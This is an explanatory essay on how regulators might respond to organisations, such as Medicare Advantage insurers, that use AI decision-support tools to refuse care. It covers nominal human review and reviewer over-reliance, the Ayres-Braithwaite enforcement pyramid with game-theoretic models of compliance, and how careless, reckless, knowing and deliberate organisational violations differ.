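# Matching enforcement to intent: how regulators could respond to organisations that use AI to support decisions

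## AI decision support, the organisations that deploy it, and their regulators

AI decision support is software that produces scores, rankings or recommendations for decisions about people, where a human formally decides or can intervene. Employers use it to sort job applicants, lenders to score borrowers, health insurers to judge whether a treatment merits payment, and public agencies to select benefit claims for closer review. An organisation that uses such a system in its own work is called a deployer. Some deployers break the rules that govern these decisions, but their intent varies. One may not know that its system rejects people it should accept, while another may have bought the system for that reason. Many regulators use the enforcement pyramid, a model that starts with advice and moves to sanctions when a firm does not respond. Whether this model suits deployers depends first on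 who does what in such a decision and how much control the deployer has over the result.

### One refusal and the parties to it

In June 2019 an American patient entered a skilled nursing facility. naviHealth's nH Predict program compared the patient with similar earlier patients and projected a need for 16.6 days of care. On the seventeenth day, according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused to cover further care. The case appears in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which the Subcommittee's majority staff wrote from more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. All three companies sell Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people.

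*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes two of the roles in such a case from the European Union's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. NaviHealth was therefore the provider of nH Predict. The insurer whose plan covered the patient was, on a plain reading, the deployer, because it held the authority to refuse payment even where naviHealth exercised that authority as a contractor. A reviewer, usually a nurse or doctor, looks at the request and signs the refusal. The patient is the affected person and usually receives only a letter.

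An AI tool's provider and deployer can belong to the same corporate group. UnitedHealthcare, a deployer, became a sister company of its provider, naviHealth, when its parent group bought naviHealth in 2020. But Humana, a competitor of UnitedHealthcare, has used naviHealth as an outside contractor since 2017.

The insurance-industry critic Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that patients appealed only about 12% of the refusals that Medicare Advantage plans issued in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the success rate does not mean that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Still, many wrong refusals may go uncontested.

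### What the deployer decides

All three insurers told the Subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests, and that a person made every refusal. Such software could still do harm, because the deployer chooses how many cases reach a person, how many people there are to review them, and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the machine.

The first of these choices is the threshold, the score at which the system's output has consequences. In 2019 CVS tested a model that approved some inpatient admissions automatically and left the rest to staff. It ran the same model over the same requests at two settings. At "Maximize savings" the model approved a request only where CVS expected to save more in labour than it would lose through wrong approvals. At "Maximize auto-approvals" the model kept approving requests until the two amounts were equal. For Medicare Advantage members,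 the stricter setting produced a net saving of about $3.6 million and the looser one a net loss of more than $400,000. The difference arose because "Mistake" approvals, CVS's label for approvals of requests that its own staff thought it should have refused, rose from 1.5% to 2.1%. CVS built this model itself, but a firm that buys its software can often set a threshold in the same way. CVS told the Subcommittee that it used the model only for analysis in those years; it began using the model for approvals in 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities.

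A stricter threshold on a system of this kind sends more people to the reviewers rather than refusing them itself, so staffing matters. In January 2019, CVS projected that requests in the division that handled Medicare Advantage would grow by 16% over the year while the clinical team shrank from 242 people to 220. Without more automation, that would mean about 28% more requests per reviewer. CVS planned to use automation to handle the extra requests.

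Time per case can fall for good reasons. In 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a tool that points clinicians to the relevant evidence in a file, after hearing that it cut each review by six to ten minutes. The committee also considered a model that had raised the refusal rate in tests, and heard that the extra refusals came from contrary evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That explanation may be right, because a tool that finds more evidence can be more accurate and also refuse more people. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care (the care that follows a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, and the Subcommittee could not determine how much of the rise the software caused.

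Targets put the most direct pressure on reviewers. According to Potter, who draws on press reports of internal documents, naviHealth set a goal for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Applied to a single stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Such a target gives reviewers a strong reason not to depart from the projection, even though they are formally allowed to.

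Deployers can increase refusals without software. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed to reviewers how much these hospitals cost. The Subcommittee found no evidence either way on whether predictive software contributed. The pandemic had lowered the 2020 rate, which makes the rise look larger; the 2022 rate was 7% above the 2019 rate.

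### Real and nominal human review

Human review is a person's check of the system's output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux propose a test for whether a person is part of a decision. If no output can take effect without the person's contribution, that person is a "gate", so a compulsory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become. A person who can only veto an output that would otherwise go ahead is a "switch". The test concerns the person's causal role, not their attention, so someone who signs every refusal without reading it passes. Baum and Laux accept this, and add that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it effectively.

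*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct (a person exhausted by the work lacks it), and the intention to do the job properly. If an overseer signs off on decisions without these conditions in place, the review is only nominal.

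The best-known case of apparently nominal review involves very simple software. ProPublica, with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system named PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The system flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of accepted tests and treatments, and former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. By that account, the doctors had the power to intervene but not the knowledge. Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, that it matches codes to speed up payment, and that nobody goes without care because it applies only after treatment. The reply does not rebut the 1.2-second average. Whether PxDx counts as AI also matters little here, because a doctor who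 signs a list of refusals without reading it adds nothing to the decision, however the list was produced.

Pressure can thin out a review that starts as a real one. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe the monthly dashboard on which Cigna compared its medical directors. Cigna allotted a time to each type of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors:

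score = (cases of each type × minutes allotted to that type, summed) ÷ minutes worked

A doctor who spends the whole day on requests allotted four minutes each, and takes six minutes on every one, scores 67% on Cigna's dashboard. Cigna told one doctor, Debby Day, to reach at least 70% or risk dismissal. Day was reviewing nurses' recommendations, but the score would be calculated the same way for a machine's. Cigna says that the dashboard served mainly to plan staffing, that the reporters' copy of it was inaccurate, and that the company expects thorough and independent reviews.

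However, short reviews do not prove bad faith. Faas and colleagues asked experts to oversee an AI system that graded student answers, and gave them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A well-meaning deployer could easily set up the same task and believe it was a safeguard. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of this illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

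### Over-reliance

Even a reviewer with time and good intentions may agree with an AI system when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, in which people accept an incorrect output or hand over a decision they should have kept, typically without intending to.

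*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public on an identification task. In easy trials where the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of the cadets followed it. Most people in both groups therefore caught the error, but these were easy cases and no employer was tracking the participants' time.

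People do far worse under other conditions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An insurer's reviewer may also see a long run of sound recommendations before a bad one, so their situation is closer to the radiologists' than to the cadets'.

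People also correct an AI's mistakes less often when a correction takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A former medical director at Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that refusing was much quicker than approving, because the nurses had already supplied the wording for a refusal; Cigna says that refusals take longer. In either case, the deployer designs the form and so decides which answer takes the reviewer more work.

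In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did make their errors larger. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who worked with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and were more accurate overall than people who worked alone, so these errors are not a case for removing the software.

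### What regulators can do

An organisation that deploys AI usually answers to the regulator of its own trade, such as an insurance or employment authority, and is increasingly also subject to laws that give deployers specific duties. Regulators have different powers, and few have all of the following.

| Measure | What the regulator does | What it might mean for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Explains what the rules require | A notice that a projected length of stay cannot settle an individual case |
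| Warning | Tells a firm that it appears to be in breach and what may follow | A letter about refusals that reviewers sign unread |
| Audit order | Makes a firm open its records or submit to an outside examination | Independent doctors re-examine a sample of refusals |
| Agreed undertaking | Accepts a firm's binding promise to change, often in place of a penalty | The insurer drops its targets and reports on its reviews |
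| Fine | Makes the firm pay | A sum for each wrongful refusal, or one for the whole practice |
| Order to stop | Forbids a practice or withdraws permission to operate | The insurer may no longer use the tool, or may not sell new plans |
| Referral for prosecution | Hands the evidence to prosecutors | Possible charges against the company or its managers |

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, already applies the two mildest forms of scrutiny to insurers. In February 2024 it told them that AI may help predict a patient's length of stay, but that the coverage decision must rest on the individual's circumstances. The Subcommittee objected that CMS had not explained how an insurer should keep the prediction from influencing the decision. CMS also audits insurers every year, and in 2015 it cited 56% of the contracts it audited for clinically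 inappropriate refusals. But it was not collecting refusal rates by type of care. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall refusal rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how the insurers responded. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published a letter in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (2026) arguing that little had changed. It cited Humana's refusal rate for skilled nursing facility requests, which rose from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% by June 2024. But June 2024 was only four months after the guidance, and a refusal rate does not show why an insurer refuses.

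### Three insurers, one refusal

Suppose three insurers use the same tool, and each stops paying for a patient's care on the seventeenth day although the patient still needs it. An employee approved each refusal.

The mistaken insurer's managers thought the tool they had bought assessed the individual patient, but its projection was an estimate based on similar patients. They told reviewers to rely on the projection, and they sincerely believe that the reviewers catch the exceptions.

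The indifferent insurer has had the warning signs for a year. Its reviewers almost never depart from the tool's recommendations, and most patients who appeal win. Nobody at the insurer has asked why, because an inquiry would cost money and might bring an unwelcome answer.

The calculating insurer wanted shorter stays. It chose the tool because its projections were short, set a target that made it risky for reviewers to disagree with the tool, and kept the reviewers so that it could tell the regulator that a person makes every decision. If the refusals come to light, the reviewer who signed them is also the easiest person to blame.

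All three insurers save money by refusing, so the benefit to the firm does not distinguish them, but each calls for a different response. The mistaken insurer may need only an explanation, and a heavy fine would punish it for something that advice could have corrected. The indifferent insurer already has enough information and needs a reason to act on it. Guidance on proper review would mostly show the calculating insurer what to imitate. But the file on any of these patients will contain a projection, a signature and a letter, so the regulator must choose its response without knowing which kind of insurer it is dealing with.

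## How the enforcement pyramid works

A regulator that cannot tell whether an insurer made a mistake or broke the rules on purpose can still start gently and see how the firm responds. The best-known form of this approach is the enforcement pyramid, from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite, a criminologist, had studied how inspectors dealt with coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He and Ayres asked when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade, rejecting both the view that companies obey the law only under threat and the view that gentle persuasion is enough.

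### Moving up and coming down

The example in the book has six levels. Most enforcement happens at the base, where inspectors try to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter. A firm that ignores the letter faces a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of its licence. The width of each level represents the share of enforcement that takes place there, so the pyramid narrows as it rises. Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about this shape than about the particular levels, which they thought might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking.

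The regulator moves up and down the pyramid by tit-for-tat. It cooperates until the firm cheats, then responds with a tougher measure. Before each further step up, it warns the firm and gives it time to comply. Once the firm complies, the regulator goes back to cooperating and treats the firm's law-abiding side as its true character, because a firm that expected harsh treatment whatever it did would have no reason to reform.

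Deciding how much the regulator should remember is harder. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow from the political theorist Robert Goodin the advice to forgive but never forget. In their example, an Australian nursing-home inspection is a single episode. The team visits, negotiates a report and a plan of action with the home, and checks over the next month or two that the plan has been carried out. A year or two later a new episode begins, and the home gets a fresh start, although the inspectors still know how it behaved last time. Ayres and Braithwaite lean towards repeating the full round of persuasion even for a home that gave way only at the threat of prosecution, since they warn against writing anyone off as incorrigible. They also reject repeated punishment of a firm that now complies, because the state would lose its legitimacy.

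They drew a second pyramid for whole industries. At its base, an industry regulates itself. If firms abuse that freedom, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The top two levels are ordinary government rules, with discretionary punishment at the lower level and mandatory punishment at the higher one.

### Why persuasion comes first

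Persuasion takes fewer resources than prosecution. A mine inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Firms that expect punishment also look for loopholes. Legislators close each loophole with a narrower rule, and inspectors end up checking for small, visible breaches instead of the faults that cause them.

The larger argument is that people comply from mixed motives. Braithwaite watched nursing-home managers agree to expensive changes in places where the authorities never prosecuted. When he asked why, they told him that it was the law or that the inspector was right. Two owners of otherwise dismal homes went on caring, at a loss, for residents who had run out of money. Some managers set a minimum standard of care and maximised profit above it, while others gave the best care their budgets allowed. The same manager could be generous one time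 and greedy the next. A regulator that treats all these people as greedy insults the ones who are acting from duty, and may lose their goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who has honestly misread a rule. He fights if the auditor accuses him of cheating, but apologises and pays if the auditor assumes he made a mistake.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the fieldwork shows such motives exist, but not how common they are. They also cite more than 50 experiments in which conspicuous rewards or pressure weakened people's later willingness to do a task unprompted. The experiments they describe used children and college students, so the results may not apply to a company's legal department.

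Inspectors also learn more when they are friendly than when they act like police officers. Braithwaite often saw a safety manager or head nurse take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it.

But persuasion alone invites abuse. Chester Bowles, who worked in the US government's price-control office during the Second World War, reckoned that about 20% of firms would obey any rule and about 5% would try to evade it. The remaining 75% would probably obey, but only if they believed that the government would punish the 5%. These figures are an official's impression and not a measurement, but they explain why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted some punishment even in an industry of mostly decent firms.

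### A firm that cares only about money

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, had already made the case for starting gently even with firms that want only to cut their costs. He treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. He estimated the results of two air-pollution cases in California. In one, the firm and the agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions further, and cost less, than the equipment the law required. In the other, the two sides fought for years. He added hypothetical figures for situations in which only one side cooperates.

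| | The agency is flexible | The agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| The firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| The firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

In a single encounter, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, and they get 75 tons at a cost of $3 million when they could have had 100 tons for $2 million.

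Now suppose the agency and the firm meet every year, and the agency responds to what the firm did the year before. A firm that evades once and then returns to compliance saves $1 million this year, but next year it pays $4 million instead of $2 million. That is worth doing only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. The threshold is the same for a firm that evades every year, because it saves $1 million once and then loses $1 million in each later year. Scholz estimated that an average industrial company values next year's dollar at about 80 cents, so most firms should cooperate.

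By the same arithmetic, tit-for-tat can fail when a firm doubts that it will meet the regulator again, because it then gives less weight to next year. A firm that values a dollar next year at 80 cents does better to cheat if it puts the chance of another meeting below about 63%, since 0.8 × 0.63 is about 0.5. Scholz noted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while the food-processing branch of the Food and Drug Administration had one for every 77. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator meets only once. Scholz's model also requires the agency to see, at the end of each round, whether the firm complied. The less certain the agency is, the more tempted the firm is to cheat, which is a serious difficulty when the breach lies inside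 a firm's own decisions.

### Why the top has to be severe

Ayres and Braithwaite also claimed that a regulator with harsher powers will need to use them less. Part of the reason is that even a firm that expects to comply eventually can gain by delaying, because it postpones the expense and may win concessions in the bargaining. If the penalty never changes, the firm loses almost nothing by waiting. On a pyramid, each refusal brings a heavier penalty and perhaps more frequent inspections, so the firm loses more the longer it holds out.

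A severe power is nearly useless without milder ones below it. A broadcasting regulator that can only withdraw a licence will not take a television station off the air for a modest breach, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite describe five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, and a law with only two penalties, which suit C and D. The public would find both penalties too harsh for A and B, so those offences go unpunished. Both are too light for E, so a bold firm may profit from committing the worst offence. The regulator needs at least three more penalties to match its response to each offence.

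The top of the pyramid also deals with firms that no fine would deter. Some of the inspectors Braithwaite interviewed remembered nursing-home owners who resented the government so much that they let it close them down rather than comply. Fines depend on a firm weighing costs, but incapacitation works regardless because it stops the firm from carrying on the activity at all.

The evidence for the claim about height is thin. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite had worked on, found a group that almost never used their enormous powers. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a commercial bank, but it relied on quiet pressure. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". The study could not measure whether firms under these agencies complied more, and an agency may also leave a power unused because it is timid or too close to the industry.

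Firms' beliefs about a regulator may matter more than its legal powers. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on Keith Hawkins's study of British water-pollution inspectors, who presented prosecution as inevitable and humiliating even though the courts imposed trivial fines. This bluff works only until a determined firm goes to court. A regulator can also damage its own reputation, as the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal may have done in 1987 when its chairman called it "a toothless tiger".

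Scholz's model suggests that firms' incentive to cooperate depends on how much less a cooperative firm is penalised than an uncooperative one, rather than on the height of the pyramid. Raising the penalty for every firm by the same amount therefore makes cooperation no more attractive. A heavier maximum penalty helps because it leaves room for a larger difference. Similarly, according to *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the maximum sanction may not be the best one where firms can choose whether to enter a regulated activity and regulators reward a good record.

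### How a small fine can go a long way

Many regulators have no severe penalty at the top of their pyramid, because the law caps their fines. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation for why firms often comply anyway. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model and tests it. The regulator divides firms between a trusted list, which it inspects rarely, and a target list, which it inspects often. A trusted firm caught breaking the rules moves to the target list. A targeted firm that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back.

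Suppose that complying costs a firm 10 per period and that the fine is 15. A firm on the trusted list has a 0.2 chance of being inspected each period, and a violator caught there pays nothing but moves to the target list. On the target list the chance is 0.5. A violator caught there pays the fine and stays on the list, while a firm that passes an inspection returns to the trusted list. The firm values a cost in the next period at 0.9 times the same cost now.

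A targeted firm that violates expects to pay 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 per period, which is less than the 10 it would spend on complying. If it violates for ever, the present cost is

7.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 75

Now take a firm that complies while it is on the target list and violates while it is on the trusted list. Let G be its present cost when it starts on the target list, and T its present cost when it starts on the trusted list:

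G = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5T + 0.5G)

T = 0.9 × (0.2G + 0.8T)

The solution is G ≈ 38.4 and T ≈ 24.7. So for a targeted firm, complying until it gets off the list costs about half as much as violating forever, even though complying costs more than the expected fine in any single period.

A firm on the target list complies for the chance to move to the trusted list. Complying costs it 2.5 more this period than the expected fine, but gives it an even chance of moving, which would save it 13.7 (the difference between G and T). Discounted to today, that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 13.7, or about 6.2. If the regulator released only one in ten of the firms that passed, complying would cost about 86 over time, compared with 75 for violating, and the firm would go back to violating.

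Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, traced the effect to two features. Complying must improve a firm's chance of leaving the target list, and firms must be treated much more leniently on the trusted list, which is why it helps not to fine them while they are on it. By Friesen's formula, the targeted firm in this example would comply at any cost up to about 19.6, which is more than the fine. Friesen also found that the regulator could save inspections by moving firms on to the target list at random, provided that they could leave it only by passing an inspection. This variant works only for moderate compliance costs and targets, but it confirms that the prospect of release is what deters violations.

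On the trusted list, however, the firm always violates. It stays there for five periods on average and on the target list for two, so it complies 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. It never pays a fine. Still, the two lists produce more compliance than an even spread of inspections would. The regulator makes about 0.29 inspections per firm per period, and if it spread them evenly and fined every violator it caught, the expected fine would be 4.3 and no firm would comply.

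Friesen explains that targeting cannot bring about full compliance. A trusted firm will comply only if the expected fine on the trusted list exceeds the cost of complying. The threat of being moved to the target list adds no incentive, because the worst that can happen there is that the firm has to comply.

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 undergraduates, using the same inspection chances and discount factor but larger sums. Complying cost 200, while the expected fine on the target list was 150. With a 90% chance of release after a passed inspection, the students complied 63% of the time on the target list and 11% of the time on the trusted list. With a 10% chance of release, compliance on the target list dropped to 51%. The model implies that compliance on the target list would be 100% at the higher chance of release and 0% at the lower one, so the students' behaviour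 changed in the predicted direction but by much less. Every student violated at least a third of the time. The experiment is therefore evidence about people playing for money, and provides little evidence about firms that would have complied anyway.

Harrington also assumes that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the results need not hold when costs vary and the regulator does not know them. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which a regulator overlooks breaches in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. This would also produce few fines and a fair amount of compliance. A regulator that concentrates on firms with bad records may also be targeting the wrong firms. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent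 violators in regulatory settings*, found that an extra sanction under the US Clean Water Act deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones.

### How the pyramid has performed

Responsive regulation, the wider theory to which the pyramid belongs, has had a large following. *Responsive regulation (2)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) attributes this largely to timing, because the book setting out the theory appeared when debate was split between supporters of deregulation and supporters of stricter control, and it offered something to both. Because popularity does not show that a theory works, Jeroen van der Heijden, a professor of regulatory practice who writes the Regulatory Frontlines blog, reviewed the research.

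Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (1)* describes the review's method. The review started with 1,012 peer-reviewed articles and removed those that were not empirical, did not engage with the theory or did not assess its performance. That left 65, of which 30 observed the theory's performance directly and 35 did so indirectly. *Responsive regulation (4)* reports that the 30 direct studies covered 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternative in eight and worse in six. In the other ten it made no difference, or the outcome depended on how individual inspectors applied it, how firms experienced it, or which other reforms were under way.

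The split of eight to six is nearly even and the cases are not a random sample, so a regulator cannot use the count to estimate the odds of success. The measurements are also weak, because half of the eight favourable results came without figures and many studies were done less than five years after the regime began. The better documented successes include higher sales-tax revenue in Florida and larger energy savings by Chinese firms.

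The review is more useful on the conditions for success, several of which are consistent with Scholz's work. The approach works better when regulators and firms meet repeatedly, firms think long term, and the industry knows the regulator will follow through. Inspectors need training because a pyramid gives them discretion, which they may use inconsistently or to do favours. They may also pursue easy cases and leave hard ones alone.

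Starting with persuasion may not always be right. An early fine can sometimes show that the regulator is serious, and where the rule of law is weak, firms may read a friendly opening as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who reversed the pyramid when they introduced new energy-efficiency requirements. They started strictly, learned which firms were willing to comply and how those firms planned to do it, and then relaxed. This approach doesn't put persuasion first, but it still rewards compliant firms with lighter enforcement, which is what made Harrington's model work.

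### Objections and replies

Escalation can make matters worse. Van der Heijden's review cites Peter May and Robert Wood, who found that inspectors' formality can backfire past a certain point. It also cites Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk, who warned of a "vicious circle of antagonism" in their study of the Dutch food-safety authority. Firms tend to see regulators as harsher than the regulators mean to be. Those that know little about the rules are likely to experience a step up the pyramid as a threat or even as bullying.

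Ayres and Braithwaite expected punishment to cause resentment, so they wanted to keep it in the background for as long as possible. They criticised OSHA for doing the opposite by imposing constant petty fines with no serious power behind them. But keeping punishment in the background does not help with a firm that fails to respond because it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, and from the outside such a firm looks like one that refused. The book recommends advice from consultants for these firms, which is sensible provided the regulator can recognise a lack of capacity.

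Whether a firm resents a sanction may also depend on whether its people think the law is fair. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesises that the strategy succeeds where regulators have the standing to bring law and morality into line. People must support what the law requires, accept the authority of those who made it, and agree with how it defines guilt. Managers who believe they did nothing wrong may see a fine as arbitrary. The hypothesis combines existing theories with ethnographic studies and has not been tested directly.

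Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that a firm's attitude is only one of the things a regulator should respond to. Firms differ in how they operate and how they understand the rules, regulators work under institutional constraints, and enforcement tools can interfere with one another. Baldwin and Black cite a government department that deployed its staff so inflexibly that it could hardly adjust its inspections. A regulator in that position cannot escalate enforcement firm by firm. Ayres and Braithwaite could correctly answer that they had said the best strategy depends on context, regulatory culture and history. But the more the advice depends on context, the harder it becomes to say what result would count against it.

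Some of the theory's users have also reduced it to the pyramid diagram. Braithwaite has since written that flexible listening is more fundamental than the pyramid, and that without a third party in the process, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite had already recognised in 1992 that the long relationships that allow an inspector and a firm to cooperate also allow them to become too close. They proposed giving unions or public-interest groups a role in enforcement. Van der Heijden's review found that outsiders notice visible, low-risk breaches more easily than hidden, serious ones, which weakens this remedy.

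A last dispute is over whether regulators should also use rewards. The pyramid brings firms up to the legal minimum but gives them no reason to go further. Kolieb, in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, proposes a "regulatory diamond", which keeps the sanctions for firms below the minimum and adds encouragement for firms that go beyond it. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, had argued that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation, because firms cannot easily manipulate a competitive market but can try to manipulate a single regulator, and a reward gives them a reason to. He later accepted part of the case for encouragement and placed a pyramid of supports beside the pyramid of sanctions. With these supports, regulators help the leading firms raise their own standards, then use those standards to raise the standards of the others.

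## What it means for an organisation to intend a violation

A regulator deciding whether to move up the enforcement pyramid needs to know whether a firm that did not act on a warning was defying it or had not understood it. The two cases differ in intent, meaning the firm's state of mind towards the violation. Criminal lawyers developed the usual vocabulary for states of mind to describe individuals. Most of it also applies to organisations, although it is hard to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's.

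### From careless to deliberate

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a hierarchy in which blame rises with each level of intent. The names and boundaries of the levels differ between countries, but four levels are enough here.

| State of mind | Meaning | An insurer whose tool ends care too early |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Misses a risk that a reasonable firm would have noticed | Never compares the tool's projections with the care patients turned out to need |
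| Reckless | Knows of a serious risk and unreasonably carries on | Sees that most appeals succeed and changes nothing |
| Knowing | Is practically certain that its conduct will cause the violation | Learns from its own audit that one refusal in ten is wrong and changes nothing |
| Deliberate | Aims at the violation, for its own sake or as a means | Chooses the tool because it ends care early |

Ashton illustrates the difference between knowing and deliberate harm with a man who bombs an aircraft to collect on the insurance. He is not trying to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have adapted, ranks this one step below purpose, and English juries may treat it as intent even in a murder trial. The knowing insurer is in a similar position. It wants to avoid the cost of fixing the tool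 and has no wish to refuse valid claims. But it knows that if it issues 1,000 refusals next month, about 100 are likely to be wrong, even though it cannot say which.

Wilful blindness makes it harder to separate reckless violations from knowing ones. Courts sometimes treat a person who avoided confirming a fact as if he had known it. The indifferent insurer described earlier is a natural candidate for this treatment, because its managers ask no questions when they may not like the answers.

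A violation can be deliberate even if it is unlikely to succeed. An employer that buys screening software to keep out older applicants intends to discriminate, even if the software turns out to be poor at guessing age. An organisation can also intend an act without intending a violation. All four insurers in the table meant to send their refusal letters, and they differ only in their attitude to the letters being wrong.

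### Motive, capacity and harm

Motive is the reason behind the conduct. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that, however good his reason, he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his chosen means. Deployers with the same intent can also have different motives. Two lenders might both know that their scoring tool unlawfully marks down applicants over 65. One keeps the tool because it reduces losses, and the other because its managers sincerely believe that they are protecting old people from debt. A regulator would need different arguments to change each lender's mind.

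Capacity is the money, staff and knowledge an organisation needs to comply. Suppose two benefit agencies learn that their staff have no time to check the claims that software flags as suspicious. One asked its ministry for more reviewers and got none, while the other had enough reviewers but moved them to a different project. Both are now knowingly breaking the rules. The first agency could still switch the software off, so its lack of capacity is more an explanation for the violation than an excuse.

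A careless mistake can also do more harm than an intentional violation. One employer mistypes a threshold, and its software rejects 5,000 qualified applicants before anyone notices. Another sets its software to reject everyone who attended a certain religious school, and three such people apply. The careless employer has done far more damage, but few people would call it the worse offender.

### Calculators, dissenters and incompetents

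Inspectors usually think about firms in less legal terms. In the early 1980s the political scientists John Scholz, who devised the pollution game described earlier, and Robert Kagan published a study of how American officials and managers explained violations. They interviewed people at federal and Californian agencies and at firms ranging from steel foundries to nursing homes. They did not claim their sample was representative, but three explanations recurred in the interviews, and each implied a different response.

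There are three views of why a firm breaks a rule. On the first, the firm calculates that the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, so the regulator should deter it. On the second, the firm disagrees with the rule on principle, so the regulator should negotiate. On the third, the firm is incompetent because it has not understood the rule or cannot control its own staff, so the regulator should educate it.

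Two of the three insurers described earlier, the calculating one and the mistaken one, fit this scheme easily. A principled dissenter might be an insurer whose medical director thinks a projection based on thousands of patients is more reliable than one nurse's judgement, and that a rule requiring attention to individual circumstances is bad medicine. The director may be right about some patients. A regulator could ask for the evidence and agree on extra checks, or explain what the projection leaves out.

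Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement designed for one of these explanations backfires when the cause is another. Training gives a firm that breaks rules for profit more time to do so, and a heavy fine may convince a firm that objects to the rules that the agency is as unreasonable as it suspected. The explanations are also hard to tell apart, because managers who broke a rule to save money may later persuade themselves that the rule was silly.

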